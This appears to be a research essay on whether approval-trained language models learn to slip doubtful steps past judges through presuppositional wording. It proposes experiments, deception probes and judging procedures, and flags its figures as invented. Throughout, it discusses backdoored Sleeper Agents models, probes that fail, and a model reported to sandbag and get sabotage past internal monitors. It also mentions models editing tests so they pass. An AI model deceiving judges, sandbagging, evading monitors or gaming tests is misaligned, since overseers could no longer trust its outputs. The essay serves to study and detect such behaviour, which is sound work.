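Wen and colleagues called the misleading behaviour in their experiments "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which is not a finding about the model. They count misleading behaviour as unintended when the reward, training data and prompt are all ordinary and not designed to steer the model towards it. They contrast this with earlier studies that induced such behaviour. In one, researchers prompted a model to mislead people subtly. In another, Sleeper Agents, researchers trained a model to write vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

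A developer can intend to mislead readers when the model does not, and the reverse is also possible. A developer could train a model on thousands of examples that hide a doubtful step behind "now that", and the model might learn the phrase without representing any reader. A developer who innocently rewards approval might end up with a model that predicts what judges overlook. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may not notice unintended cases by checking a few examples, because they are human and can be misled too.

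Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading outputs from inside the model, but their results don't settle what the model intends either. They adapted a method that trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used such a probe on the Sleeper Agents model to separate flawed programs from sound ones, and it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. On the models that Wen and colleagues had trained with ordinary rewards, their probe did little better than guessing.

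This could mean that the trained models had no plan to mislead, that they represented their mistakes in a way the probe did not pick up, or that they didn't represent their programs as wrong. The last explanation is plausible because the tasks were hard for models of that size.

The programming experiment is better evidence that a model can mislead people without intending to, because the reward came from two automatic tests rather than from a reader. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the judges' tests, because some of its wrong programs passed all of them. A simpler explanation is that people also write simple tests, so a model trained on two simple tests will often write programs that pass a few more.

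### When the wording changes with the judge

A capable model might vary its phrasing from person to person. Suppose one engineer always opens the crack readings but skims the traffic forecasts, while her colleague does the opposite. The model asks the first engineer a question that presupposes that the traffic forecast is right, and asks the second a question that presupposes that the crack has stopped growing. According to the objection, the model could only do this by representing what each engineer tends to overlook, so it cannot be acting from habit.

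A model that uses the same phrase for everyone needs no such representation. Even the pattern with the two engineers could be two habits, provided the model can tell which engineer it is writing for. If both had judged thousands of arguments during training, the reward could have taught the model to use a different phrase with each name.

Artiga and Paternotte describe a similar puzzle about a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo. Yeroen had hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. He may have understood that Nikkie would take him for an injured rival, or he may just have learned that limping near Nikkie went well for him.

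The more finely the model adapts its wording to each judge and kind of step, the less plausible it is that it learned a separate habit for each pairing. With 20 judges and 50 kinds of step, there are 1,000 pairings to learn. In the long bridge argument, it took roughly 2,300 verdicts to show one difference clearly, and at that rate the model would need 2.3 million. Some learning would carry over between similar pairings, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if the model chose the right wording for a judge it had never encountered, after a single remark that she is paid per item, the best explanation would probably be that it represents what hurried people overlook.

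A model could have such a representation without using it to get a step past the judge. Language models learn from text that people wrote for many kinds of readers, so they probably learn a good deal about what readers notice before any training on verdicts. A teacher uses the same knowledge, without deceiving anyone, to skip what the class already accepts. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models trained on approval adapt their presuppositions to individual judges, so all of this is conjecture.

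### Can a habit turn into foresight?

It is also conjecture whether further training would turn a habit of presupposing the step into predicting how judges will react, but the reward could favour that change if judges differ. Suppose half the judges are hurried and half are careful, and that presupposing the step raises approval by 0.30 among the hurried judges and lowers it by 0.20 among the careful ones. A model that presupposes the step for everyone gains 0.05 on average, while one that does so only for hurried judges gains 0.15.

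With β = 0.1 and a starting share of 10%, a model that cannot tell the judges apart would use the wording about 15% of the time. A model that can tell them apart would use it for about 69% of hurried judges and 1.5% of careful ones. The reward therefore favours telling judges apart, however the model does it. Conditional habits may be enough for a few familiar judges, but a general representation of what people overlook would get more reward when there are many new ones.

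Foresight could also spread more directly in a model that writes out its reasoning before each question. If the model sometimes writes that the judge will probably focus on inspections, and the questions that follow win more approvals, training will reinforce that remark along with the questions. Penalties might also help foresight spread. Chen and colleagues argue that attempts to remove deception select for subtler forms. Penalising one phrase after another would make each fixed habit less rewarding, but might leave intact the model's ability to find a new phrase.

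A habit might also never develop into deliberate deception. If judges are anonymous and much alike, the model gains nothing by distinguishing them. If a stock phrase already wins most of the available approvals, the model has little more to gain from further training. Deliberate deception could even turn into habit. A model might at first reason about what the judge will overlook, and later write the same phrase without that reasoning because the phrase has become so likely on its own.

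### A model with an aim of its own

In all of these cases the pressure comes from approval. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal linked to the UK's AI Security Institute, deals with a model that has a hidden aim of its own. It starts from the fact that many tasks have a large number of acceptable answers. Among answers that earn about the same reward, such a model can choose the ones that serve its aim. For example, if researchers ask which experiments to run, it might give sound advice but never mention the problems they have missed.

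Suppose people did not prefer the presuppositional version of the bridge argument. A model with its own goal of postponing the repairs could still choose that version every time. The wording would then be deliberate, even though training on approval had not selected for it.

The proposed remedy is a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a test for bad outputs, and Alice then produces an output. Bob wins if the test flags her output and he can produce an unflagged one that scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-scoring outputs, so she can't pursue a hidden aim. If every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, as the proposal assumes, at least half of her outputs will be good.

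One commenter doubted that the method could get from half to nearly all, and preferred to penalise the model for departing from what a human would have written. The proposal's defenders replied that if most high-scoring outputs are already good, choosing among them at random will mostly produce good ones.

For the bridge question, the difficulty comes earlier, because the assumption about nearby good outputs fails. Suppose Bob's test flags any question that takes the state of the crack for granted, and Alice submits the presuppositional version, which judges approve with probability 0.72. Bob has to match that probability with a version that passes his test. If his best alternative is the neutral version, which gets 0.405, he loses. Choosing at random among the high-scoring arguments wouldn't help, since the neutral version isn't one of them.

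## How can strategic wording be told from accidental wording?

Nobody can tell from a single question why the model worded it that way, because "now that the crack has stopped growing" reads the same whether it is accidental, strategic or deliberate. Testing whether the wording is accidental requires comparing how often it appears across many questions with how often it would appear if it had no effect on the verdict.

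A few presuppositional questions in a model's output are weak evidence of strategic wording, because people ask such questions even when they are trying not to. *Clean Language Interviewing as a second-person method in the Science of Consciousness* (Nehyba and Lawley, 2020) describes four interviewers who had learned a method for avoiding leading questions. None of them gained anything from an interviewee's agreement. Two had taken an intensive three-day course, and 92% and 96% of their questions and comments counted as non-leading. The other two had attended a four-hour workshop, and their figures were 34% and 64%.

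### Deciding which questions count

Coders, the people who classify the questions, need a rule for spotting wording that takes a step for granted. A computer search for triggers is quick but unreliable. It would flag "now that the crack has stopped growing" even when the judge has just agreed that it has, and it would miss "given the stability of the crack" unless it flagged every "the". Coders can use a search to find candidates, but they still have to read them.

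A better rule uses projection. The coder gets a list of the steps in the argument and checks whether answering the model's question with either "yes" or "no" would commit the judge to each one. If both answers would, the question presupposes that step. The coder then checks whether the model has already asked this judge about the step openly. If it has, the coder doesn't count the presupposition, because the wording only refers back to her answer.

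People other than the judges should decide which steps are contested, by answering a neutral question about each one. If they saw the model's wording, they might accept a doubtful step because the wording presupposes it, as a judge might, and the step would look uncontested.

Interview researchers already have a rubric for identifying leading questions. *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022) describes a "cleanness rating" that sorts an interviewer's questions and remarks into six categories. Three cover clean questions and accurate repetitions of the interviewee's words, two cover mildly and strongly leading questions, and the last covers remarks such as "mm-hmm". A question can lead by introducing the interviewer's own content, by expressing an opinion, or by presupposing something the interviewee has not said.

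The rubric also distinguishes two types of presupposition. A structural one assumes that something exists or happened. For example, "What did you do then?" assumes that the person did something. A logical one assumes a connection, such as the assumption in "How did that make you feel?" that an event caused a feeling. Coders of the bridge argument should look for both, because the case for waiting might depend on an assumed fact ("Now that the crack has stopped growing") or an assumed cause ("How much has the lighter traffic slowed the crack?").

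However, the rubric needs three changes before it can measure a model's wording:

- **It partly depends on the answer.** A leading question counts as mild if the reply shows no sign of its influence, and as strong if the reply follows its lead. If judges became more compliant, the same questions would move from "mildly" to "strongly" leading, so coders should merge the two categories or work without seeing the answers.
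- **It can count neutral questions as leading.** Nehyba and Lawley classify questions of the form "Do you [action]?" as leading, on the grounds that a person has to imagine the action in order to understand the question. By that reasoning, "Has the crack stopped growing?" might be leading too, and the rubric could not separate the two wordings of the bridge question.
- **It expects the content to come from the interviewee.** A judge has said nothing about the bridge, so the model has to introduce almost everything. Only the part of the rubric on presuppositions carries over.

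Even experts apply the rule about "Do you" unevenly. In an interview about anger from a research textbook, Cairns-Lee and colleagues rate "Do you do or say anything when she starts doing that?" as clean but "Do you ever talk back?" as strongly leading. They give reasons for the difference, but also call rating a craft and recommend discussing borderline questions with colleagues.

Nehyba and Lawley compared the individual ratings of 630 questions from ten interviews. Two or three raters, from a pool of twelve, had classified the questions in each interview. The raters agreed on 76% of the questions on average, with a range of 50% to 88% across interviews. The average intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.72, but it was only 0.48 for one trio of raters.

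Raw agreement can mislead when most questions fall into the same category. Two raters who each flagged a random 10% of questions as presuppositional would agree on 82% of them on average. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts. One pair of raters in the study agreed on 88% of the questions in each of two interviews, but their kappa was 0.54 for one and 0.90 for the other.

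Coders seem to agree more when they have a narrow question to answer. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), seven annotators judged whether language models' answers to questions with false presuppositions accepted the presupposition, rejected it or did neither clearly. They reached a kappa of 0.82. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), GPT-4 and a human annotator labelled whether a speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and reached a kappa of only 0.33. This is a reason to ask coders whether a question presupposes a particular step rather than whether it seems manipulative.

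Some coding errors only make an effect harder to see. If coders catch 80% of the presuppositional questions and wrongly flag 5% of the others, the measured difference between two rates will be a quarter smaller than the real one. Errors that depend on what the coder knows are more dangerous. A coder who expects training to have corrupted the model may read its questions more suspiciously, so the experimenter should mix the questions from all versions of the model and hide from coders which version wrote each one.

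### Rates before and after training

The simplest test compares the model's wording before and after training on approval. Both versions should write questions about the same material, because training can also change which arguments a model makes. Wen and colleagues matched their comparison well. For 200 of the 250 questions in each task, they chose cases in which both versions were right or both were wrong, so a change in correctness could not explain a change in the verdict. Their judges also didn't know which version had produced an output, and no judge saw the same question twice.

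An experimenter studying presuppositions can make the comparison tighter by giving both versions of the model the same outline of steps, so that only the phrasing can differ. But this could hide part of the effect, since training might also change which steps the model asks about, so it is worth running the test both with and without the outline.

A rise in the rate shows that wording changed during training, but not why. For example, a model that learned to write shorter arguments might merge questions whether or not anyone doubted the steps. So the next test is whether the rise is concentrated on contested steps. We would expect this from the selection argument if the model can tell which steps are doubtful.

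Some feature of training other than human approval might also affect the wording of contested steps more than that of settled ones. To check this, the experimenter can train a second copy of the model on correct conclusions instead of approval, as Wen and colleagues did, and count the presuppositions in both models' questions.

Suppose coders classify 500 questions for each combination of step and model. These percentages are invented:

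| Share of questions with presuppositional wording | Settled steps | Contested steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 14% |
| After training on approval | 15% | 31% |
| After training on correctness | 15% | 16% |

Under approval, the rate rose by 17 points at contested steps and by 3 points at settled ones. The excess rise at contested steps is therefore

(31 − 14) − (15 − 12) = 14 points

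Under correctness, the same calculation gives (16 − 14) − (15 − 12) = −1 point.

We can judge whether chance could explain the 14 points from the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples of questions. A rate p based on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The excess rise combines four rates, so its variance is the sum of four such terms. The standard error is about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 21 points. For the twin trained on correctness, the interval is about −7 to 5 points.

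The experimenter should also compare the two trained models with each other, because a clear result for one and an unclear result for the other do not prove that they differ. After training, the gap between contested and settled steps is 16 points for the model trained on approval and 1 point for the model trained on correctness. These gaps differ by 15 points, with an interval of about 8 to 22.

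The experiment needs a fairly large sample. With 100 questions in each cell instead of 500, the interval for the excess rise under approval would run from about −1 to 29 points, and the experiment would be inconclusive. Questions from the same argument also tend to be similar, so 500 questions from 100 arguments provide less information than 500 questions from 500 different arguments. If each argument supplied five questions whose wording had a correlation of 0.2, the interval for 500 questions per cell would widen to about 5 to 23 points.

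None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. Two copies of a model trained with the same reward can develop different verbal habits because they saw the data in a different order. An experimenter who trains only one model per reward can therefore measure both models precisely and still learn little about the effects of the two rewards. She would need to repeat each kind of training several times.

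Even then, the comparison with the twin does not isolate the effect of wording on the verdict, because approval and correctness reward different conclusions and a learned reward model may have quirks that no judge shares. A stricter control would be another copy trained on approval, with a program that rewrites every question neutrally before the judge sees it. The model's wording could then not affect the verdict, which is the condition in the definition of accidental wording. If presuppositions at contested steps still rose to 31%, the extra ones would be accidental.

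### Other reasons for a rise at contested steps

Contested steps might come later in an argument than settled ones, because a model often starts with what everyone accepts. Later questions presuppose more because they build on what came before. A constant difference between contested and settled steps does not bias the result, because it exists before training and the calculation subtracts it. But training could also widen the difference, for instance by teaching the model to connect its questions more smoothly.

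Suppose the approval-trained model uses presuppositional wording in 11% of its questions in the first half of an argument and 35% in the second half, regardless of whether the step is contested. If five-sixths of the contested steps but only one-sixth of the settled ones come in the second half, the rates would be 31% for contested steps and 15% for settled ones, as in the table. Position alone would then explain the apparent concentration on contested steps.

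The experimenter can rule out a step's position as the explanation by comparing contested and settled steps at the same point in an argument or, better, by putting the steps in random order in the outline. Excluding references back to the judge's own answers also removes much of the natural increase in presuppositions as the argument proceeds.

Contested steps may also take longer to explain. "The crack has stopped growing" might need a sentence about noisy sensors, while "the bridge carries cars" needs none, and longer explanations are more likely to contain clauses that begin with "now that" or "since". Comparing steps that need about the same amount of explanation would help distinguish this effect from strategic wording.

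Training might also have changed what the model treats as true. If approval training makes it more confident that the crack has stopped, it may presuppose this more often because it no longer treats the question as open. The wording would then be sincere, whether or not the crack has stopped, but the rates of presupposition would look the same as if the wording were strategic.

### Putting the step back into the question

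The next test measures how much presupposing a contested step raises approval. The experimenter takes arguments in which the trained model did this, has someone rewrite them to ask about the step separately, and shows the two versions to different judges. If the rewritten versions get no less approval, the original wording isn't currently raising approval.

Rewriting usually changes more than the experimenter intended. A language model asked to remove a presupposition may also shorten the sentence, correct its grammar or make it sound less confident. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for studying what reward models respond to, deals with this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and the method compares the two rewrites rather than comparing one rewrite with the original.

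For example, suppose judges approve 60% of the original arguments, 47% of the neutral rewrites, and 56% of the versions where a second rewrite restores the presupposition. Approval falls by 13 points between the originals and the neutral rewrites. But restoring the presupposition should have brought approval back to 60%, so about 4 of those points seem to come from the rewriting itself. The presupposition then accounts for the other 9 points, provided the two rounds of rewriting have similar side effects.

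Removing a feature also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), language models rewrote texts directly, and another model rated the quality of the rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing it. A method that guided the rewriting with evidence raised the removal score to 9.32. The attributes were not presuppositions, and the ratings came from a model, but making a question neutral also requires a removal, so coders should check that the presupposition is gone. The experimenter also still needs the version of the bridge example that leaves the step out, to separate the effect of "now that" from the effect of sparing the model a vote.

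The size of the fall can be checked against the rates. In the invented table, the odds of presuppositional wording at contested steps are about 2.4 times as high after approval training as after correctness training. Under the formula for training with a penalty, at β = 0.1, this ratio corresponds to an approval advantage of about 0.09, or 9 points. A measured advantage of that size would be enough to explain the gap if training came close to its optimum. An advantage of 1 point would raise the odds by only about a tenth, so something else would have to explain most of the gap.

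For this check, the experimenter should measure the wording's advantage on the training reward as well as on human verdicts. The test cannot show by itself that training selected the wording, because a phrase from an engineering report might happen to please judges even if training never selected it.

### Telling the model what the judge can do

If the model words its questions with the judge's reaction in mind, the wording should depend on what it expects her to be able to do. To test this, the experimenter can tell the model that the judge has an extra button for rejecting a question's assumptions, and that pressing it counts as rejecting the whole argument. If the wording were just a fixed habit, it would stay the same after this message.

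The message might also change the wording simply because it mentions assumptions, which could remind the model to avoid them, as a style guide would. A control message should therefore mention assumptions just as prominently but give them no effect on the verdict, for example by saying that the judge can comment on a question's assumptions after she has decided. If the share of presuppositional wording at contested steps fell from 31% to 18% with the message about the button, but only to 29% with the control, most of the fall would depend on the consequence for the verdict.

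Such a result would be good evidence that the model adapts to the judge. But if some judges in training had such a button, a conditional habit could also produce the result, so the test is more informative if the message describes something that never occurred in training.

No change is harder to interpret. It fits both accidental wording and a habit that approval selected, since such a habit persists after the reward has gone. It could also fit deliberate wording, if the model treats the message as unreliable or predicts that judges will find the button too awkward to use. Coders should also look for substitute presuppositions, since a model that stops using "now that the crack has stopped growing" might start asking about "the stable crack".

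### Asking the model about the step

The last of the six tests is to ask the model directly, in a separate conversation, whether it believes the step it presupposed. The conversation should be separate because a model that has just argued for waiting may stick to its position.

One yes-or-no question is not enough to establish what a model believes, because models tend to agree. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested three models on the policies of four German political parties. They asked about each policy once with "yes" as the correct answer and once with "no". GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". For a smaller model from the company Mistral, the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. An experimenter who only asked "Has the crack stopped growing?" could easily mistake a model's tendency to agree for what it believes.

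Their remedy was to ask each version of the question three times and count the correct answers. A model that answered correctly all six times had a strong correct belief, while one with two or three correct answers showed little sign of any belief. For the bridge, the experimenter could ask "Has the crack stopped growing?" and "Is the crack still growing?" several times each and check whether the answers are consistent.

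If the model consistently answers that the crack is still growing but keeps writing questions that presuppose the opposite, the wording is not a sincere mistake. This mismatch does not by itself show that the model is deceiving the judge, because Lachenmaier and colleagues found a similar one in a setting with nobody to deceive. They asked models direct questions and also questions that presupposed a false claim, such as whether voters had discovered that a party held a position it did not hold. In cases where GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false presupposition on all three attempts only about 53% of the time. The models were answering questions rather than writing them, but the result suggests that a model can have the right information and fail to use it when the wording implies the opposite.

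If the model believes the step, its wording may still be strategic or even deliberate. The answers mainly help to distinguish a sincere error from indifference. To help make that distinction, the experimenter can also change the sensor readings and see whether the wording changes to match.

### Looking for a plan inside the model

Measuring how often a model presupposes contested steps can show that training on approval made this wording more common, but not whether the model now predicts that the judge will overlook the step. A model could presuppose 31% of contested steps out of habit or according to a plan. Researchers have therefore tried to detect deception in a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes for each word.

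Researchers usually do this with probes like the one Wen and colleagues adapted. A common score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random deceptive output above a random honest one.

The probe that scored 99.3% on the Sleeper Agents model needed only one pair of short exchanges as training data. In both, somebody asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Earlier researchers subtracted the internal activity for "yes" from the activity for "no", then measured how far the activity for each program pointed in the resulting direction.

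Wen and colleagues' version did little better than guessing on their own approval-trained model, even though they replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best result. They concluded that methods which catch deliberately induced deception may not work on misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

The Sleeper Agents model has a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which may have made it unusually easy to probe. A backdoored model behaves differently when the trigger is present, so a probe can succeed by telling the two modes apart. A model that gradually learned to write "now that" may have no separate mode to find. The probe's failure is therefore compatible with the wording being a habit, though it doesn't prove that it is.

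### Newer evidence on deception probes

More recent work shows that probes break easily and that researchers can sometimes repair them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. But it also cites an experiment in which the average score across four models dropped to 0.376 on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probe. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest and deceptive outputs the wrong way round. The results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

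The paper's experiments suggest that information about what the model treats as true was still present, but the probes had learned to track what the model said instead. A probe trained only on truthful answers cannot learn to separate the two, because in those cases they are the same. If the model later says the opposite of what it treats as true, a probe that tracks its statements will be wrong nearly every time, and such probes did score near zero. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's last layer, even when reward had taught the model to answer falsely.

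*The Truth Was Never Gone* also bears on whether deception selected by training looks different inside a model from deception that somebody requested. The experimenters initially saw an apparent difference, but it did not recur when they compared models from other families whose outward behaviour matched. So there is no reliable internal signature yet to separate the two.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four possible reasons why probes fail:

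- The model represents deception in a simple way that something else easily masks.
- The representation has several dimensions, and a probe finds only one of them.
- The probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanies deception.
- The probe's training examples were too narrow.

The paper's results support the last explanation, at least for changes of style. Probes trained on text in many styles scored about 0.98 on styles that were not in their training data.

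Broader training may still not produce one probe that detects every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all cases raised the average score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the best probes were chosen after seeing the results. Even so, it suggests that a probe for deliberate presuppositions should be built for that purpose, not borrowed from lie detection.

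A detector of deliberate wording would be difficult to build because its training examples are harder to make than the true and false statements used to train a lie detector. It needs some examples in which the model presupposes a step because it expects the judge to miss it, and others in which the model writes the same words out of habit. An experimenter could instruct a model to produce the deliberate examples, but would then have to show that a probe trained on requested deception also detects unrequested deception.

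A probe may also respond to the text rather than the plan behind it. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes to track persuasion through a conversation, using the internal activity of a model that had processed the conversation but not written it. The probes often located the point where a listener gave in or refused. But in one failed attempt at persuasion, the estimated chance of success rose when the speakers exchanged pleasantries at the end. Such probes can help find persuasive passages, but they cannot show what the writer intended.

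Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if deliberate wording were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are deliberately worded, and the probe catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 deliberately worded questions and 495 others, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The probe would be more useful for comparing groups of questions, such as those about contested steps before and after training, than for judging whether any one question was deliberately worded.

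A model may represent what hurried engineers overlook without using that information to choose its wording. To show that the wording is deliberate, an experimenter would have to alter this representation inside the model and check whether the wording changes.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If the model wrote there that the engineer would probably doubt the crack had stopped, and that it had better mention this claim only in passing, the remark would be the most direct evidence of deliberate wording. It would still be worth checking whether the wording changes when the experimenter deletes the remark.

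The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence, and in some recent models it is weaker than it used to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra's safety card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

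OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that it found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

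That limit is little reassurance here, because wording a question takes very little reasoning. To plan a long sabotage, a model would have to work through many steps, some of which would probably show up in its chain of thought, but it can choose "now that" over "has" without writing anything down. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the wording is therefore about equally consistent with habit and deliberate choice.

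### The tests against the three kinds of wording

The table gives the result expected from each kind of wording, assuming the experimenter has dealt with position and the other confounds. The last row is not one of the six tests.

| Test | Accidental | Strategic but not deliberate | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare rates before and after approval training | No rise, or a rise for unrelated reasons | Rise | Usually a rise, unless the model already did it |
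| Compare contested with settled steps | No excess rise at contested steps | Excess rise, if the habit can depend on how doubtful a step is | Excess rise, if the model expects judges to doubt those steps |
| Train a twin on correctness | Similar rates in both models | Higher rate under approval | Higher rate under approval, unless the model has an aim of its own |
| Rewrite the questions neutrally | Approval may or may not fall | The training reward falls | The model expects approval to fall, but may be wrong |
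| Tell the model that the judge can reject assumptions | No change beyond the control message | No change, unless training taught a conditional habit | Fewer or subtler presuppositions, if the model believes the message |
| Ask the model about the step | Usually believes it | May believe it, doubt it or have no stable view | May doubt it, or believe it and consider the judge too cautious |
| Use probes and read the reasoning | No sign of a plan | No sign of a plan | Possible signs of a plan, but their absence proves little |

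## Which judging procedures would remove or reverse the pressure?

Training on approval favours questions that presuppose a contested step only while they win more approval than neutral versions. Changing the judging procedure might remove this advantage, and with it the pressure, or reverse it, so that the model does better by asking about the contested step openly. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model that writes its own sub-questions. The available evidence comes from trivia quizzes, models that check facts, experiments with human judges and proofs about debate. The figures in the bridge example are still invented.

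### A third answer

The simplest change is to give the judge a third button beside "yes" and "no", labelled "This question assumes something I do not accept". An engineer who doubts that the crack has stopped growing could then say so without answering the question about inspections. The developer could also distinguish her objection from an ordinary "no".

The button helps only if judges notice the assumption. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested a similar option on 98 students in Germany, who answered 40 trivia questions. Half of the questions contained a false detail, like the one about Moses and the Ark. Every question included the answer "can't say", which students were told to choose if the question could not be answered. On the 20 distorted questions, students chose the answer that accepted the false detail 9.74 times on average, and "can't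 say" 7.88 times. They also chose "can't say" for an average of 2.12 of the 20 sound questions.

Some students may not have known the right name, since others from the same population got only about 70% of these details right when asked openly. But carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation, because letting people win or lose money on their answers in later experiments reduced the errors only slightly.

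Suppose engineers used the button as the students used "can't say", so that 39% of doubters and 11% of everyone else pressed it, and each press counted as a rejection. The presuppositional version of the bridge argument would pass with probability 0.541 and the neutral version with probability 0.286. The advantage would fall only from 0.315 to 0.255, partly because false alarms penalise the model for splitting up its argument. They can occur on any question, and the neutral version has three questions while the presuppositional version has two.

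American courts deal with false alarms better. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness, "How fast was the car going when it ran the red light?", but nobody has testified that the light was red. The opposing lawyer can object that the question "assumes facts not in evidence". If the judge agrees, the witness doesn't answer and the first lawyer has to establish the colour of the light before going on, but the objection doesn't decide the case.

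The third answer could work the same way. An engineer who pressed the button would next see the question "Has the crack stopped growing?" If she had pressed it needlessly, she would say "yes" and carry on, so a false alarm would add one question instead of losing the whole argument. At the students' rates, though, the advantage would still be about 0.25, because 61% of doubters would never press the button. To reverse the pressure, the developer could also deduct reward whenever an engineer pressed the button and then rejected the step. This would happen about 20% of the time, so each deduction would have to equal at least 1.3 approvals.

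Some judges would never press the button, out of haste or politeness, and others would press it far too often. A developer could detect both habits by mixing in test questions, some with assumptions that every engineer accepts and some with assumptions that no engineer should accept. But even a perfect judge could not use the button against an argument that leaves out the contested step.

### A list of assumptions

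The developer could show the judge a list of what each question takes for granted and have her vote on every item, rather than rely on her to notice the assumptions. For the combined bridge question, the list would include "The crack has stopped growing". If engineers voted on this item as they vote on the open question, the presuppositional version would pass exactly as often as the neutral one.

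People catch more errors when they judge a claim directly, but they still miss some. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that in the original study of the Moses illusion, people gave the mistaken answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. When they instead judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, the error rate was 26.5%. The statements also put the false name at the beginning, which may explain part of the improvement.

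The main drawback of listing presuppositions is the length of the list. If an argument has 20 questions with five presuppositions each, the judge has to vote on 100 extra items, most of them harmless, such as whether there is a bridge. If she mistakenly rejects 2% of the harmless items, and a single rejection defeats the argument, only about 13% of sound arguments will pass. So the list should contain only steps of the justification, and someone has to decide which items those are.

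The developer might save the judge's time by having another model check the list. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied such methods, many of which extract a question's presuppositions and check each one. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to reject the most true ones. To find out why, the researchers gave models ready-made presuppositions and asked whether each was true. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions about cancer, but also 69% of the true ones. On simpler facts from a database, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and 24% of the true ones.

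Because most questions are sound, even a moderate rate of false alarms can make them outnumber the correct ones. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from real users and found a false presupposition in about 13%. If each question had one presupposition to check, and the model performed as it did on cancer, 100 questions would produce about 12 correct alarms and 60 false ones. When the researchers weighted their results by this 13%, the best method overall was to answer the question without a special check.

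An engineer with the sensor readings might do much better than these models. The results support letting her decide whether each assumption is true and using a model only to find the assumptions.

### Neutral rewriting by a second model

A second model could also rewrite each question before the judge sees it. It would turn "Now that the crack has stopped growing, would a yearly inspection be enough?" into one question about the crack and another about inspections. If it did this perfectly, the first model's wording could not affect the verdict, and the advantage would be zero no matter what judges tend to overlook. The rewriting model would only have to recognise that the question assumes the crack has stopped, not know whether it has, so it would avoid the fact-checking that caused most of the trouble for Wang and colleagues.

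A dedicated rewriting model would still have to detect the presupposition. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a test built from patients' questions with false presuppositions, no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of them, and GPT-4o corrected only 5.8%. Having several models discuss a case as a medical team did not solve the problem. The models' task was to help patients, and they had no instruction to look for assumptions. Wang and colleagues found that models usually detect more false presuppositions when their instructions mention them, so a dedicated rewriting model should do better than these models did.

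If the rewriting model caught a random 90% of presuppositional questions, the advantage would fall from 0.315 to about 0.03. But the 10% it missed would probably not be random. They might share a form that it doesn't detect, and that form would keep the full advantage, so training on the verdict would favour it. The developer would have to keep testing the rewriting model on the trained model's latest questions. She should also avoid training the rewriting model on the judges' approval, because this would favour the wording it is supposed to remove.

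Rewriting also prevents the judge from seeing the original argument. If the rewriting model dropped a condition, such as a limit on heavy lorries, she would approve or reject an argument that the first model never made.

### Rewarding correct conclusions or penalising triggers

When someone can check the conclusion, the developer can reward the model for being right, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison, so two wordings of the same argument earn the same reward. But conclusions are often hard to check. For the bridge, it might take years to learn whether the conclusion was right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checks capture less of what matters as tasks become broader, and that many tasks need human judgement. Models also find ways to cheat, such as editing a program's tests so that they always pass.

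A developer could combine the two rewards. If approval made up 20% of the reward and correctness the other 80%, the advantage of the presuppositional wording would fall from 0.315 to 0.063. At β = 0.1, that wording's share would rise from 10% to about 17% instead of 72%. The pressure is proportional to the weight on approval, so some remains as long as approval counts at all.

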